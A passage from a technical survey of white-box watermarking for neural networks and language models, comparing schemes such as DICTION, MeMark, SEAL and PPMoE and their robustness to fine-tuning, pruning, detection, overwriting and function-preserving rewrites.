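bit j = 1 if the average of P(a)ⱼ over many noise images is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

For example, outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three images average 0.67, so the bit is 1. She can use as many images as she likes.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux count low storage among their method's advantages because, they say, the owner only has to record the mean and standard deviation of the noise. But the owner also has to keep the projection network, which has about 197,000 weights when the marked layer has 512 units, the hidden layer has 256 units and the message has 256 bits. The corresponding DeepSigns matrix has 65,536 entries, and the owner could regenerate it from a random seed.

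Noise triggers also weaken the usual argument for reading the watermark from activations, because a thief has no reason to preserve how the network responds to noise. Even so, DICTION's watermark had no bit errors in the fine-tuning tests its paper reports, perhaps because training on ordinary images changes those responses very little.

### Results for 256 bits

Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded 256 bits, the length of a standard SHA-256 hash, in the second-to-last layer of four small image classifiers. They compared DICTION with DeepSigns and with ResEncrypt, which reads its message from the weights. Every scheme gave back all 256 bits from every network, so the differences lie in the accuracy:

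| Network and images | No mark | DICTION | DeepSigns | ResEncrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.06% | 98.06% | 97.73% | 97.57% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.17% | 85.65% | 85.18% | 84.98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.70% | 91.58% | 91.36% | 90.84% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.75% | 98.68% |

DICTION leads DeepSigns on all four networks, by 0.22 to 0.47 percentage points. Any one of these gaps could come from random variation between training runs. But if the schemes were equally good, DICTION would lead on all four only about one time in 16, so the results slightly favour it.

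According to the article's abstract, accuracy stays within 0.5% of the unmarked network's, but the small convolutional network lost 1.52 points. Most of that loss seems to come from the training run, not the message. When the researchers later fine-tuned the marked network on ordinary images, its accuracy rose to 86.81% and every bit of the message was still correct.

Both the 2022 preprint and the 2025 article say that the extra loss term sometimes improves accuracy, as Wang and Kerschbaum suggested for RIGA. But accuracy did not improve for any of the four networks in the 2025 comparison.

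The choice of layer seems to matter little. On ResNet-18, Bellafqira and Coatrieux also tested the activations of two convolutional layers, the activations of all layers together, and a deeper projection network. They found no wrong bits in any version, even after attacks.

### Using a neuron's own threshold

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) watermarks spiking neural networks without using a projection. These networks pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values and can run on very little power. Each neuron keeps a running total, the membrane potential, which rises with incoming pulses and leaks away over time. When the potential reaches the neuron's threshold, the neuron fires and the potential resets.

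The key consists of a secret input, the message, and a position for each bit. Each position specifies a layer, a neuron in that layer, and a time step. The bit is 1 if the neuron's potential at that time step is at or above its threshold just before it would fire, and 0 otherwise.

The owner trains the message in with a cross-entropy loss. For each position she computes

m = (v − v_th) / τ

where v is the potential, v_th is the threshold and τ sets the scale. The loss compares σ(m) with the wanted bit. With a potential of 0.7, a threshold of 1 and τ at 0.5, m is −0.6 and σ(m) is 0.35, so the position currently reads 0. If the wanted bit is 1, training raises the potential. The pulse itself would give no such guidance, because it stays absent until the potential reaches the threshold.

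The total loss is

L = L_task + λ_fid · KL(M₀ ‖ M) + λ_wm · L_wm

The middle term measures how much the outputs of the marked network M differ from those of a frozen original M₀ on ordinary inputs. DICTION also keeps a frozen original, but uses it only as an example of an unmarked network when training the projection network.

The largest test used SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215.4 million weights. Riaño and colleagues made 20 marked copies, each with its own 64-bit message. In every copy, at least 51 of the 64 bits matched, the minimum their rule requires for an ownership claim. Allowing up to 13 wrong bits is useful because each bit depends on one neuron at one moment, whereas a random matrix would spread it over a whole layer.

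They also adapted DICTION to spiking networks. It recovered the message as well as MeMark did and affected the network's performance about as much. MeMark's advantages are therefore practical, since the owner doesn't have to store a projection network and the marked network reveals less of the message when the secret input is absent.

### Shifting the activations for known facts

SEAL, which Dai and colleagues published in November 2025, marks the activations of ordinary language models by editing the weights, without training the model. (An unrelated scheme for low-rank adapters has the same name.)

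Each bit uses one fact that the model already predicts with high confidence. The owner draws two random directions at right angles to each other, v₀ for a 0 and v₁ for a 1. She then looks at the activations h for the last token of the fact's subject, such as "Paris", in a chosen layer, and searches for a shift d that turns them toward the right direction. The search minimises

−log P(o) + λ_KL · KL(y ‖ p) + λ_MSE · ‖p − y‖²

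P(o) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the first term preserves the fact. The list p contains the results of comparing h + d with the direction vectors of all the bits, and y is 1 for the wanted vector and 0 for the others.

In a two-dimensional example, v₀ is (1, 0), v₁ is (0, 1) and the activations are (3, 1). The verifier compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The activations have a cosine of 0.95 with v₀ and 0.32 with v₁, so the bit is 0. After a shift of (−1, 2), the activations are (2, 3), the cosines are 0.55 and 0.83, and the bit is 1.

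Real models need a proportionally much smaller shift. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given list of activations, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. A shift of a few percent of the activations' length can therefore determine the bit.

The edit then changes one table of weights in the layer by

Δ = (Σ dᵢkᵢᵀ)(C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where kᵢ is the list of values that enters the table for fact i, and C summarises such lists for ordinary text. C limits the side effects on everything else the model knows, but also weakens the mark. For a single fact, the edit produces a fraction s/(1 + s) of the planned shift, with s = kᵀC⁻¹k. If s is 9, the activations move by 90% of what the owner intended. Facts whose values stand out from ordinary text have a larger s, so the edit can reach them more precisely.

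The default message has 64 bits. For messages of 64 to 512 bits, Dai and colleagues misread less than 0.1% of the bits on average from unmodified models. They tested 1,024-bit messages only with black-box reading.

They measured the effect on quality with 15 language tasks and three models of seven or eight billion weights:

| Message length | Average change in score, in percentage points | Largest change on a single task |
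|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 128 bits | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| 256 bits | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 512 bits | 5.8 | 15.1 |

Dai and colleagues describe the effect as negligible. All 60 figures behind these averages are positive, so they are probably absolute differences, and some may be gains. Even so, an average change of 5.8 points is substantial. Their description is easier to defend for the 64-bit version, though 2.2 points is still more than most of the losses in the image classifiers.

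### Choosing directions that survive compression

In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) use a loss term to train the message into the activations. Before training, they choose directions in which the activations are important to the model's function and stay stable under compression.

They read the activations of the last token of an input, in a layer halfway through the model. Each direction u gets the score

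λ = (uᵀFu) / (uᵀCu)

The matrix F measures how much the model's loss changes when the activations shift. C measures how much the activations change under three artificial distortions: squeezing them into fewer dimensions, adding random noise and setting a tenth of them to zero. A direction's score is its sensitivity divided by its distortion. A direction with a sensitivity of 8 and a distortion of 2 scores 4, while one with a sensitivity of 1 and a distortion of 0.1 scores 10. The second is the better carrier by this measure, although the model depends on it less.

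Solving the generalised eigenvalue problem Fu = λCu gives the directions in order of score. The researchers leave out those scoring above 60% of the maximum, because marking them would harm the model too much, and those with very low scores. They keep the best k of the rest, where k is between 16 and 64 depending on the model.

The evidence for leaving out the top directions is mixed. When Ding and colleagues included them, Llama 2's perplexity was 7.30 instead of 5.91, but the model answered slightly more questions correctly on both benchmarks.

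For each input, let z be the activations along the chosen directions, measured from their average in the original model. The owner draws one secret key vector bⱼ per message bit, all at right angles to one another, and codes each bit yⱼ as +1 or −1. The watermark loss, summed over the bits and averaged over a set of secret inputs, is

L_wm = Σⱼ max(0, γ − yⱼ · bⱼᵀz / ‖bⱼ‖)

With a margin γ of 5, a projection of 3 adds 2 to the loss if the bit is +1 and 8 if it is −1. Once a projection is 5 or more on the correct side, its term is zero and no longer pushes it. The cross-entropy in Uchida's scheme never reaches exactly zero, so it keeps pushing projections further toward the correct side.

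The full loss is

L = L_LM + 10 · L_wm + 0.1 · L_con

L_LM is the ordinary language loss, and L_con keeps z close to its original values on ordinary text. The owner trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update to add to each weight matrix. The verifier reads each bit by averaging its projection over the secret inputs and taking the sign.

Every bit was correct before the attacks. After them, the share of correct bits changes in steps of 12.5%, which implies that the messages in the main tests had eight bits. The comparison model in the table below went through the same kind of fine-tuning without the watermark.

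| Model | Perplexity, no mark | Perplexity, marked | HellaSwag, no mark and marked | ARC-Easy, no mark and marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.30 | 5.91 | 66.4%, 64.8% | 71.6%, 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.83 | 6.20 | 68.6%, 67.8% | 79.6%, 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.35 | 7.24 | 67.0%, 66.8% | 75.8%, 73.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.68 | 17.25 | 68.6%, 69.0% | 77.0%, 77.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 59.52 | 77.31 | 67.4%, 60.4% | 72.2%, 66.2% |

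HellaSwag tests common sense and ARC-Easy tests school science. Each score is based on 500 questions, so a change of a point or two means little. DeepSeek's losses of seven and six points are harder to dismiss. But its perplexity was already very high without the watermark, so something may have gone wrong in the fine-tuning of both versions. When Ding and colleagues embedded the message in Llama 3 using a different text dataset, its ARC-Easy score fell by 8.5 points.

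This is a lot of harm for eight bits, which can distinguish only 256 customers. The researchers found that up to 16 bits did no further harm, but at 32 or 64 bits the perplexity rose above 150, which made the model useless, though the message was still readable. The number of dimensions also limits the message length. A space of k dimensions has room for only k vectors at right angles to one another, so when k is 16 or 32, a 64-bit message can't meet the scheme's condition on the keys.

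### Steering the choice of experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces one large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. PPMoE, the scheme in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, encodes its message in these routing choices.

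The message is a sequence of 16 symbols with four possible values each, or 32 bits in total. Each position in the sequence has its own secret trigger, a rare string such as "zephyrquartz" at the start of a prompt. The owner also assigns each position to a layer, which several positions may share, and designates a different expert in that layer for each of the four values. If the router picks the expert for value 2 at the last token of the prompt, the symbol is 2. The owner avoids designating the most popular experts because the router would often pick them anyway.

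She doesn't change the router or the experts. For each value at each position, 64 in all, she trains a LoRA add-on for the attention layers that come before the router. The add-on shifts the activations entering the router so that the designated expert wins:

L_mark = max(0, m + highest score among the other experts − score of the designated expert)

With a margin m of 1, the loss is 3 when the designated expert scores 1 and the best other expert scores 3. The loss reaches zero when the designated expert is one point ahead. Further terms keep the experts for the other three values from being selected, keep the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original, and stop an add-on from reacting to another position's trigger.

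To mark a licensee's copy, the owner adds the 16 add-ons for that licensee's symbols to the weights. The add-ons are created once, during training, and each message is then written by editing the weights. Add-ons trained separately can interfere with each other, so during training the owner regularly switches on a random set of 16 and corrects them jointly. Without this step, the researchers recovered the complete message from only 25 of 50 copies of one model.

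The verifier can read the symbols by running the triggers and comparing the router's choices with those of the unmarked model. She can also read them from the weights by subtracting the unmarked weights, which leaves the sum of the add-ons, and using a regression to find which add-ons are present. In the tests, the regression coefficients were above 0.9998 for the add-ons in the copy and about 0.0001 for the rest. Anyone who has the unmarked model and the full set of add-ons can therefore find the message as easily in the weights as in the activations, but the owner keeps both secret.

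The researchers marked 50 copies of each of five models, including Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4, and read every symbol correctly with both methods. They also read 32-symbol (64-bit) messages without error.

PPMoE changed perplexity by an average of 2.3% relative to the unmarked model, compared with 12.2% for PathMark, an earlier routing scheme that needs a new training run for each message. The researchers' averages count decreases as well as increases, and PathMark's perplexity was lower than the unmarked model's in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The averages therefore show that PPMoE stays closer to the original model, but not that it does less harm.

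Task scores are a better guide to quality. Across the five models, PPMoE lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average. The loss was larger in mathematics and programming, at 2.3 points, and nine of the ten scores in those areas fell. Accuracy on questions about basic facts hardly changed. The researchers describe reading comprehension as largely stable, but it had the biggest single loss, with DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropping from 45.7% to 38.3%.

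## Fine-tuning, pruning, detection and overwriting

A thief may fine-tune a stolen network for a new task, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or embed his own message. Each of these changes the weights and therefore the activations. A message bit flips when the values that carry it cross the threshold between reading a 0 and reading a 1. The owner therefore wants those values to be much farther from the threshold than a thief is likely to move them.

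### Why random changes do little harm

A message in the lowest bits of the weights doesn't even survive saving the file in a 16-bit format.

A projection over many weights is much steadier, because random changes partly cancel out. In the main experiment of Uchida and colleagues, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum of 576 filter averages, and a typical sum lies about 7.6 from zero. If every average shifts by a small amount ε, the sum moves by about

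24ε if the shifts are random, and 460ε if they all push the same way

Random shifts of 0.01 move the sum by only 0.24, which is 0.01 times the square root of 576. Coordinated shifts of the same size, which embedding uses, move it by 4.6. Ordinary changes to a model are closer to random shifts.

The same calculation applies to rounding. If a thief rounds every weight in the layer to a multiple of 0.05, a typical weight changes by 0.014, the average over 64 filters by 0.0018, and the sum by about 0.04, which is far too little to flip a bit. Uchida and colleagues did not test rounding because they expected it to matter less than pruning, and this estimate supports that expectation.

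A change in any earlier layer can disturb a message in the activations. Averaging over many trigger inputs removes the variation between inputs, but not a shift that affects all of them.

### Fine-tuning

Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a wide residual network and then trained it again without the watermark term. Every bit was still correct, whether the two training runs used the same images or different ones. The remaining watermark loss shows how much safety margin was left. The last two columns convert this loss into the distance from zero each sum would have if all bits were equally strong.

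| First training, then fine-tuning | Loss before | Loss after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Caltech-101, then CIFAR-10 | 0.0060 | 0.0156 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning used up less than a fifth of the margin in both cases.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux tried to make fine-tuning more disruptive by starting it at ten times the final learning rate of the original training, so that the network could move to a different solution. They lowered the rate again after 20 epochs. Each network carried a 256-bit watermark, and the table gives the share of wrong bits after 50 and 100 epochs.

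| Network and images | DeepSigns (read from activations) | ResEncrypt (read from weights) | DICTION (read from activations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 9.8%, 14.5% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0%, 2.3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 14.1%, 16.4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 34.0%, 33.2% | 52.3%, 52.7% | 0%, 0% |

According to the article's abstract, competing methods fail under fine-tuning and overwriting, with error rates above 30%. For fine-tuning, this is true only for LeNet, the network with the smallest marked layer. ResEncrypt did as well as DICTION on the other three networks.

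The damaged DeepSigns message in LeNet is still evidence that the mark was there. After 50 epochs, 87 of its 256 bits were wrong, but random bits would match the message this well only about once in five million tries.

The DeepSigns results also depend on how Bellafqira and Coatrieux set it up, since they wrote their own implementation. They say that DeepSigns resists fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting when the message is short. The weighting of the loss terms may also matter. An earlier round of the same experiments used a different weighting and gave error rates of 21% to 54% after 50 epochs, although 12.5% of the bits in LeNet were already wrong before the attack.

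An attacker can choose a learning rate that destroys the watermark faster than it harms the network. Li and colleagues describe an attack that combines such a learning-rate schedule with elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for the task. The other weights, which may carry much of the message, can still change freely.

Wang and Kerschbaum tested RIGA, the scheme with a neural network as its extractor, against high learning rates. In one test they doubled the rate every ten epochs. Accuracy fell after each of the later increases and sometimes recovered, but the bit error rate hardly changed until the network was beyond repair. In another test they started at rates between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in the original training, and recorded the accuracy once more than 15% of the bits were wrong or the watermark loss exceeded 0.1:

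| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy once the message was damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 97.8% | about 10% |
| Gender in photographs of faces, two classes | 96.2% | 50% to 52% |
| Star ratings of food reviews, five classes | 83.3% | 20% to 23% |

These accuracies are about what random guessing would give. At the lowest rates, the attack never damaged the message that much. A thief would have to make the network useless to remove the mark this way. Wang and Kerschbaum did not test elastic weight consolidation, which might preserve more of the accuracy.

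Distillation defeats white-box schemes because a new network trained on the stolen network's outputs has its own weights and activations. Wang and Kerschbaum concede that a white-box mark that leaves the outputs unchanged cannot protect against distillation. Nagai and colleagues call it a serious attack in theory but doubt that it matters much in practice. It does take more work than copying a file, since the thief needs suitable data and enough computing power to train a network.

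### Pruning

Pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to a weighted sum. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 65% account for only about 17% of the total squared size, and the smallest 80% for about 35%.

Uchida and colleagues pruned the marked layer of their network, removing the smallest weights first. All 256 bits were still correct after they removed 65% of the weights, and two were wrong at 80%, which an error-correcting code could easily repair. The message deteriorated faster when they removed weights at random or started with the largest. They cite pruning rates of 16% to 65% in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and 42% to 78% in those of VGGNet, two well-known image classifiers. Ordinary pruning would therefore leave the mark readable or nearly so. They don't report how well the pruned network performed its task, so the experiment doesn't show how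 much performance a thief would lose by pruning further.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux found that DICTION's message survived the removal of 90% to 95% of the weights, depending on the network. ResEncrypt tolerated 80%, and DeepSigns was more vulnerable. When pruning caused many bit errors, the network had also lost much of its accuracy.

Wang and Kerschbaum could still read RIGA's message on two of the three networks after pruning 99% of the weights. The message also survived when they removed the largest 95% of the weights. On the third network, a recurrent one, pruning 95% of the weights made about 20% of the message bits wrong and reduced the network's accuracy to around 40%.

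Wang and Kerschbaum conclude that RIGA doesn't concentrate its message in any particular group of weights. But the extractor is a trained network, and it may have learned to output the owner's message for a list of weights that are almost all zeros, since its only counterexamples during training were ordinary unmarked weights. Running the same extractor on an unmarked network pruned just as heavily would show whether this happened, but they don't report that test. DICTION's learned projection raises a similar question.

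### Detecting the mark

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the scheme of Uchida and colleagues changes the distribution of the weights. Uchida and colleagues had concluded from a histogram that a random matrix hides the mark. Wang and Kerschbaum could detect the mark from the change in distribution, estimate the length of the message, and use that estimate to overwrite it.

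Li and colleagues trace the change to the watermark loss, which increases the variance of the weights. Every message bit pushes the filter averages along its own random row of the matrix. The pushes are unrelated, so their variances add up, and a longer message spreads the averages more widely. For M averages near zero and T bits, the smallest changes that bring every weighted sum to a distance p from zero shift a typical average by about

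p · √(T / (M(M − T − 1)))

With 576 averages and a distance of 7.6, the spread is 0.17 for a 128-bit message and 0.28 for a 256-bit message. An attacker who knows how strongly such schemes usually embed their messages can infer the message's length from the spread.

Uchida and colleagues' histogram showed individual weights, which made the mark harder to see, but an attacker can average the 64 filters. If the filters vary independently, averaging reduces that variation to about an eighth but doesn't shrink the mark, because the mark shifts all 64 in the same direction.

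Bellafqira and Coatrieux measured the spread of individual weights in the marked layer of their four networks. The table gives the standard deviations.

| Network | No mark | Uchida's scheme | ResEncrypt | DeepSigns | DICTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Small convolutional | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
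| LeNet | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Uchida's scheme widened the distribution about sevenfold in the fully connected network and fourfold in ResNet-18. In LeNet, however, the spread was half that of the unwatermarked network, so an attacker who looked only for unusually large variance would miss the watermark.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux fairly conclude that DICTION disturbs the weights very little, although DeepSigns came closer to the spread of the unmarked weights in the small convolutional network, and ResEncrypt did in ResNet-18. DICTION has a clearer advantage in the activations, whose mean in LeNet was 1.70 both without a mark and with DICTION, but 0.22 with DeepSigns. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported that DeepSigns preserves the distribution of activations, so the two groups' implementations may differ here too.

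Simple statistics such as the mean and variance can miss subtler patterns. In a property inference attack, the attacker trains many networks, some marked and some unmarked, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks for each scheme and tested the classifier on 200 more. They assumed the attacker had the training data and knew the network's design and which weights were marked.

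On the MNIST network, the attacker's classifier was right more than 95% of the time for Uchida's scheme and for RIGA without its hiding mechanism, and more than 90% of the time for DeepSigns. The hiding mechanism trains the marked network against a detector of its own. When Wang and Kerschbaum applied it to all three schemes, the classifier's accuracy rarely rose above 60%. Guessing on 200 networks would usually give between 43% and 57%, so the attacker had at most a slight advantage. The results for the other two tasks were similar.

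This is good evidence that the hiding mechanism works against this kind of classifier. An attacker with a different kind might still do better, because the marked network was trained to fool only one detector. But few thieves could afford to attack a large model this way, because they would first have to train hundreds or thousands of similar networks.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux ran the same type of attack on DICTION with 700 marked and 700 unmarked copies of LeNet. The classifier scored about 50% on new networks, no better than guessing. But it scored only 60% on the networks it had trained on, so it may have been too weak to learn much. Wang and Kerschbaum showed that their classifier could detect marks embedded without any attempt to hide them. Bellafqira and Coatrieux report no such check, which makes their result less convincing.

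*Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* hides the mark by choosing the distribution of the marked weights in advance. In a detector of computer-generated images with a 256-bit watermark embedded in its weights, the marked weights had a standard deviation of 1.3252, compared with 1.3205 for the others. An attacker could do little with this 0.4% difference, but matching variances alone wouldn't rule out a successful property inference attack.

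### Overwriting

An attacker who embeds a second message with the same method changes the same weights the owner used, and the changes are coordinated to fit his own key rather than random. Yao and colleagues explain that different messages often require conflicting changes to the same weights during training, so their scheme, NeuralMark, embeds each party's message in mostly different weights.

Uchida and colleagues embedded a second 256-bit message in the layer that held the first. In preliminary experiments on three layers of increasing size, this flipped 30.9%, 8.6% and 0.4% of the original bits.

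A simple calculation explains these numbers. Suppose both messages have T bits and are equally strong, and the attacker makes the smallest changes to the M averages that will embed his message. He then weakens the owner's weighted sums by a fraction t = T/M and adds random disturbances to them. With r = T/(M − T − 1), the expected share of flipped bits is

Φ( −(1 − t) / √(r · (1 + t(1 − t))) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the smallest layer, t is 0.44, so the owner's sums keep 56% of their strength on average. The random disturbances are typically as large as the sums were originally, which is enough to flip many of them.

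| Averages in the layer | Flipped bits, calculated | Flipped bits, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The measured difference in the last row is one bit out of 256, so the agreement is close throughout. Message strength doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels out when both messages are equally strong. Having many more averages than bits protects the owner.

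That protection is limited because the attacker can embed a stronger message than the owner did. By the same calculation, a second message three times as strong would flip about 20% of the bits even in the largest layer. The model would presumably lose more accuracy, but the experiments don't measure how much. Nagai and colleagues accept that overwriting destroys the mark when the attacker knows where it is. An attacker who doesn't know can write to every layer, but this takes much more computation.

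In this calculation, the damage comes from the small overlaps with all 256 rows combined, so no single row of the attacker's matrix needs to resemble one of the owner's. Two random rows of 576 numbers are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04. The calculation therefore doesn't support the explanation of Wang and Kerschbaum, who attribute the damage to chance resemblances between the two matrices.

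RIGA was tested against an attacker who had the original training data, knew the marked layer and embedded a new 256- or 512-bit message with a new key in every epoch. Every bit of the owner's message survived on all three networks.

This attack may be weaker than it looks, because RIGA trains the extractor along with the network. The attacker can therefore train his extractor to produce his message from the existing weights, which hardly need to change. Uchida's matrix is fixed, so only the weights can change. Wang and Kerschbaum also tried overwriting a message with a different scheme from the one that embedded it and found this ineffective for every combination, which is better evidence for RIGA's robustness.

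Bellafqira and Coatrieux found that DICTION's 256-bit message survived overwriting on all four of their networks. They assumed the attacker knew the marked layer but not the owner's message or projection. The table gives the share of wrong bits after the attacker embedded a second message of 256 or 512 bits.

| Network | DeepSigns | ResEncrypt | DICTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 19.9%, 27.7% | 52.7%, 52.7% | 0%, 0% |
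| Small convolutional | 36.7%, 41.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.1%, 43.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| LeNet | 48.4%, 48.4% | 40.6%, 41.8% | 0%, 0% |

DICTION also trains its projection, so an attacker who uses the same method may again have little reason to change the network.

The DeepSigns figures conflict with two other reports. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues claimed that DeepSigns withstands overwriting significantly better than earlier white-box methods. Wang and Kerschbaum also found it robust, in a test on MNIST where overwriting removed the mark from Uchida's scheme. Message length can't explain the second conflict, because Wang and Kerschbaum also embedded 256 bits in a version of LeNet. The two groups may have embedded the message at different strengths or run the attack for different lengths of time. These results suggest that DeepSigns can survive overwriting in some configurations,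 but not reliably.

Common test conditions would make such conflicts easier to resolve, and MPAI's standard already includes an evaluation of watermarking with a loss term.

### Attacks on marked language models

Language models are so large that most tests use light fine-tuning or standard compression, and few involve an attacker who adapts to the scheme.

Zhang and Koushanfar attacked EmMark, which adds one to or subtracts one from weights at secret positions, in the four-bit version of OPT-2.7B. They first added one to between 100 and 500 randomly chosen weights per layer, and more than 99% of the message survived. But almost any scheme with secret positions would pass this test, because a layer has about 14 million weights on average, so even 500 random changes per layer should hit fewer than one of the 7,680 marked weights in the whole model.

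In the second attack, the attacker used EmMark itself with a different seed and settings, and took the activations from the quantised model because he did not have the original. He changed 100 to 300 weights per layer, and more than 95% of the owner's bits were still correct. This is a harder test because the attacker's scoring tends to select the same kinds of weights as the owner's.

Zhang and Koushanfar argue that an attacker couldn't change more weights without ruining the model. At 300 random changes per layer, perplexity exceeded 100. At 300 changes chosen by EmMark, average accuracy on the four test sets fell below 20%. But guessing would score about 31%, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers, perhaps because of a numerical fault. If so, a more careful attacker might be able to change many more weights before the model's performance dropped.

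They did not test pruning or fine-tuning, which they consider inapplicable. They say that pruning an already compressed model breaks it, and that fine-tuning a quantised model usually adds small adapters and leaves the stored weights unchanged. But a thief could convert the weights back to full precision, merge the adapters into them and quantise the result again. A marked weight would then lose its bit if it moved by a single quantisation step.

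*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Lenovo researchers, tests its watermark on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B. Detection was 100% after the 16-bit weights were reduced to eight or four bits, except for the multi-user version in four-bit Gemma, where it was 84%. Pruning 10% of the model left detection at nearly 100%. Detection declined at higher pruning rates, but beyond 30% the models' accuracy also dropped significantly.

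They also fine-tuned the models for five epochs on three datasets, the largest with 100,000 entries. Most marked rows still passed the single-row test, which requires a row to rank among the 20% closest to zero. The paper's 99.96% success rate for identifying the owner is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that each of the 50 rows passes with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and that 30 passes are enough. For Gemma, with an assumed probability of 70% and a threshold of 28 rows, the calculated rate is 98.77%. The rows are unlikely to be fully independent, because the verifier multiplies all of them by the same matrix. If fine-tuning distorts that matrix, many rows could fail together.

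The most deliberate attack in the paper is collusion, in which several customers average their copies. In one configuration of Llama3-8B, the researchers could still identify up to eight colluders, but the number varied with the settings.

They argue that the mark would survive a second mark from the same scheme, but they don't test this. The argument is sound for the single-user version. Llama 3 has about 128,000 embedding rows, so an attacker who marks 50 at random has only about a 2% chance of hitting any of the owner's 50. But the multi-user version also adds noise to the unmarked rows, so an attacker who used it on a stolen copy would disturb nearly all of the owner's marked rows. Nobody has measured the effect.

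Brown and colleagues tested their timestamp against a short fine-tuning run but not against deliberate removal. Ding and colleagues' main tests use eight-bit messages, which are too short to compare usefully with 256 bits in an image classifier.

The table lists the main results by scheme. Percentages of wrong bits refer to 256-bit messages unless the table gives another length.

| Scheme | How the owner writes the message | Read from | Attack | Result |
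|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-bit replacement | Weight editing | Weights | Saving in a 16-bit format | Message lost |
| EmMark, OPT-2.7B, 40 bits per layer | Weight editing | Weights | Adding one to up to 500 random weights per layer | Over 99% of bits correct |
| EmMark, same model | Weight editing | Weights | Second EmMark message, up to 300 changes per layer | Over 95% of bits correct |
| Lenovo's invariant-based scheme, three language models | Weight editing | Weights | Quantisation to eight or four bits | 100% detection, except 84% for multi-user Gemma at four bits |
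| Lenovo's scheme, Llama3-8B | Weight editing | Weights | Fine-tuning for five epochs | 99.96% success, calculated |
| Uchida's scheme, wide residual network | Training-time | Weights | Fine-tuning | 0% wrong |
| Uchida's scheme, same network | Training-time | Weights | Pruning 65% or 80% of the layer | 0 or 2 bits wrong |
| Uchida's scheme, same network | Training-time | Weights | Second 256-bit message | 30.9%, 8.6% and 0.4% wrong in three layers |
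| Uchida's scheme, MNIST network | Training-time | Weights | Property inference | Over 95% detection accuracy |
| RIGA, three networks | Training-time | Weights | Fine-tuning at high learning rates | Message damaged only when accuracy fell to chance |
| RIGA, three networks | Training-time | Weights | Second message of 256 or 512 bits | 0% wrong |
| RIGA, three networks | Training-time | Weights | Property inference | Detection accuracy rarely above 60% |
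| ResEncrypt, four networks | Training-time | Weights | Fine-tuning for 50 epochs | 0% wrong on three, 52.3% on LeNet |
| DeepSigns, four networks | Training-time | Activations | Fine-tuning for 50 epochs | 0% to 34.0% wrong |
| DeepSigns, four networks | Training-time | Activations | Second message of 256 or 512 bits | 19.9% to 48.4% wrong, though robust in Wang and Kerschbaum's test |
| DICTION, four networks | Training-time | Activations | Fine-tuning, or a second message of 256 or 512 bits | 0% wrong |
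| DICTION, LeNet | Training-time | Activations | Property inference | About 50% detection accuracy, with a possibly weak classifier |

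## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting change what a network computes, so a thief who uses them to destroy a watermark risks harming the model. A function-preserving rewrite avoids this risk because it changes the weights or their layout but leaves every output the same. It requires no data or further training, and the thief doesn't have to know which watermarking scheme the owner used.

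### Three rewrites of a two-neuron layer

The two-neuron ReLU layer from the transformer example shows how this works. Its input is again 3, and neurons A and B have offsets of −1 and 1.

Suppose the owner's key subtracts the second neuron's number from the first neuron's. She reads a positive result as 1 and a negative result as 0. She can apply the key to the incoming weights or to the activations.

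| Layer | Incoming weights | Activations | Outgoing weights | Output | Bit from weights | Bit from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 0.5, 3 | 14.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B swapped | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 0.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B scaled up by 4 | 2, 4 | 5, 16 | 0.5, 0.75 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
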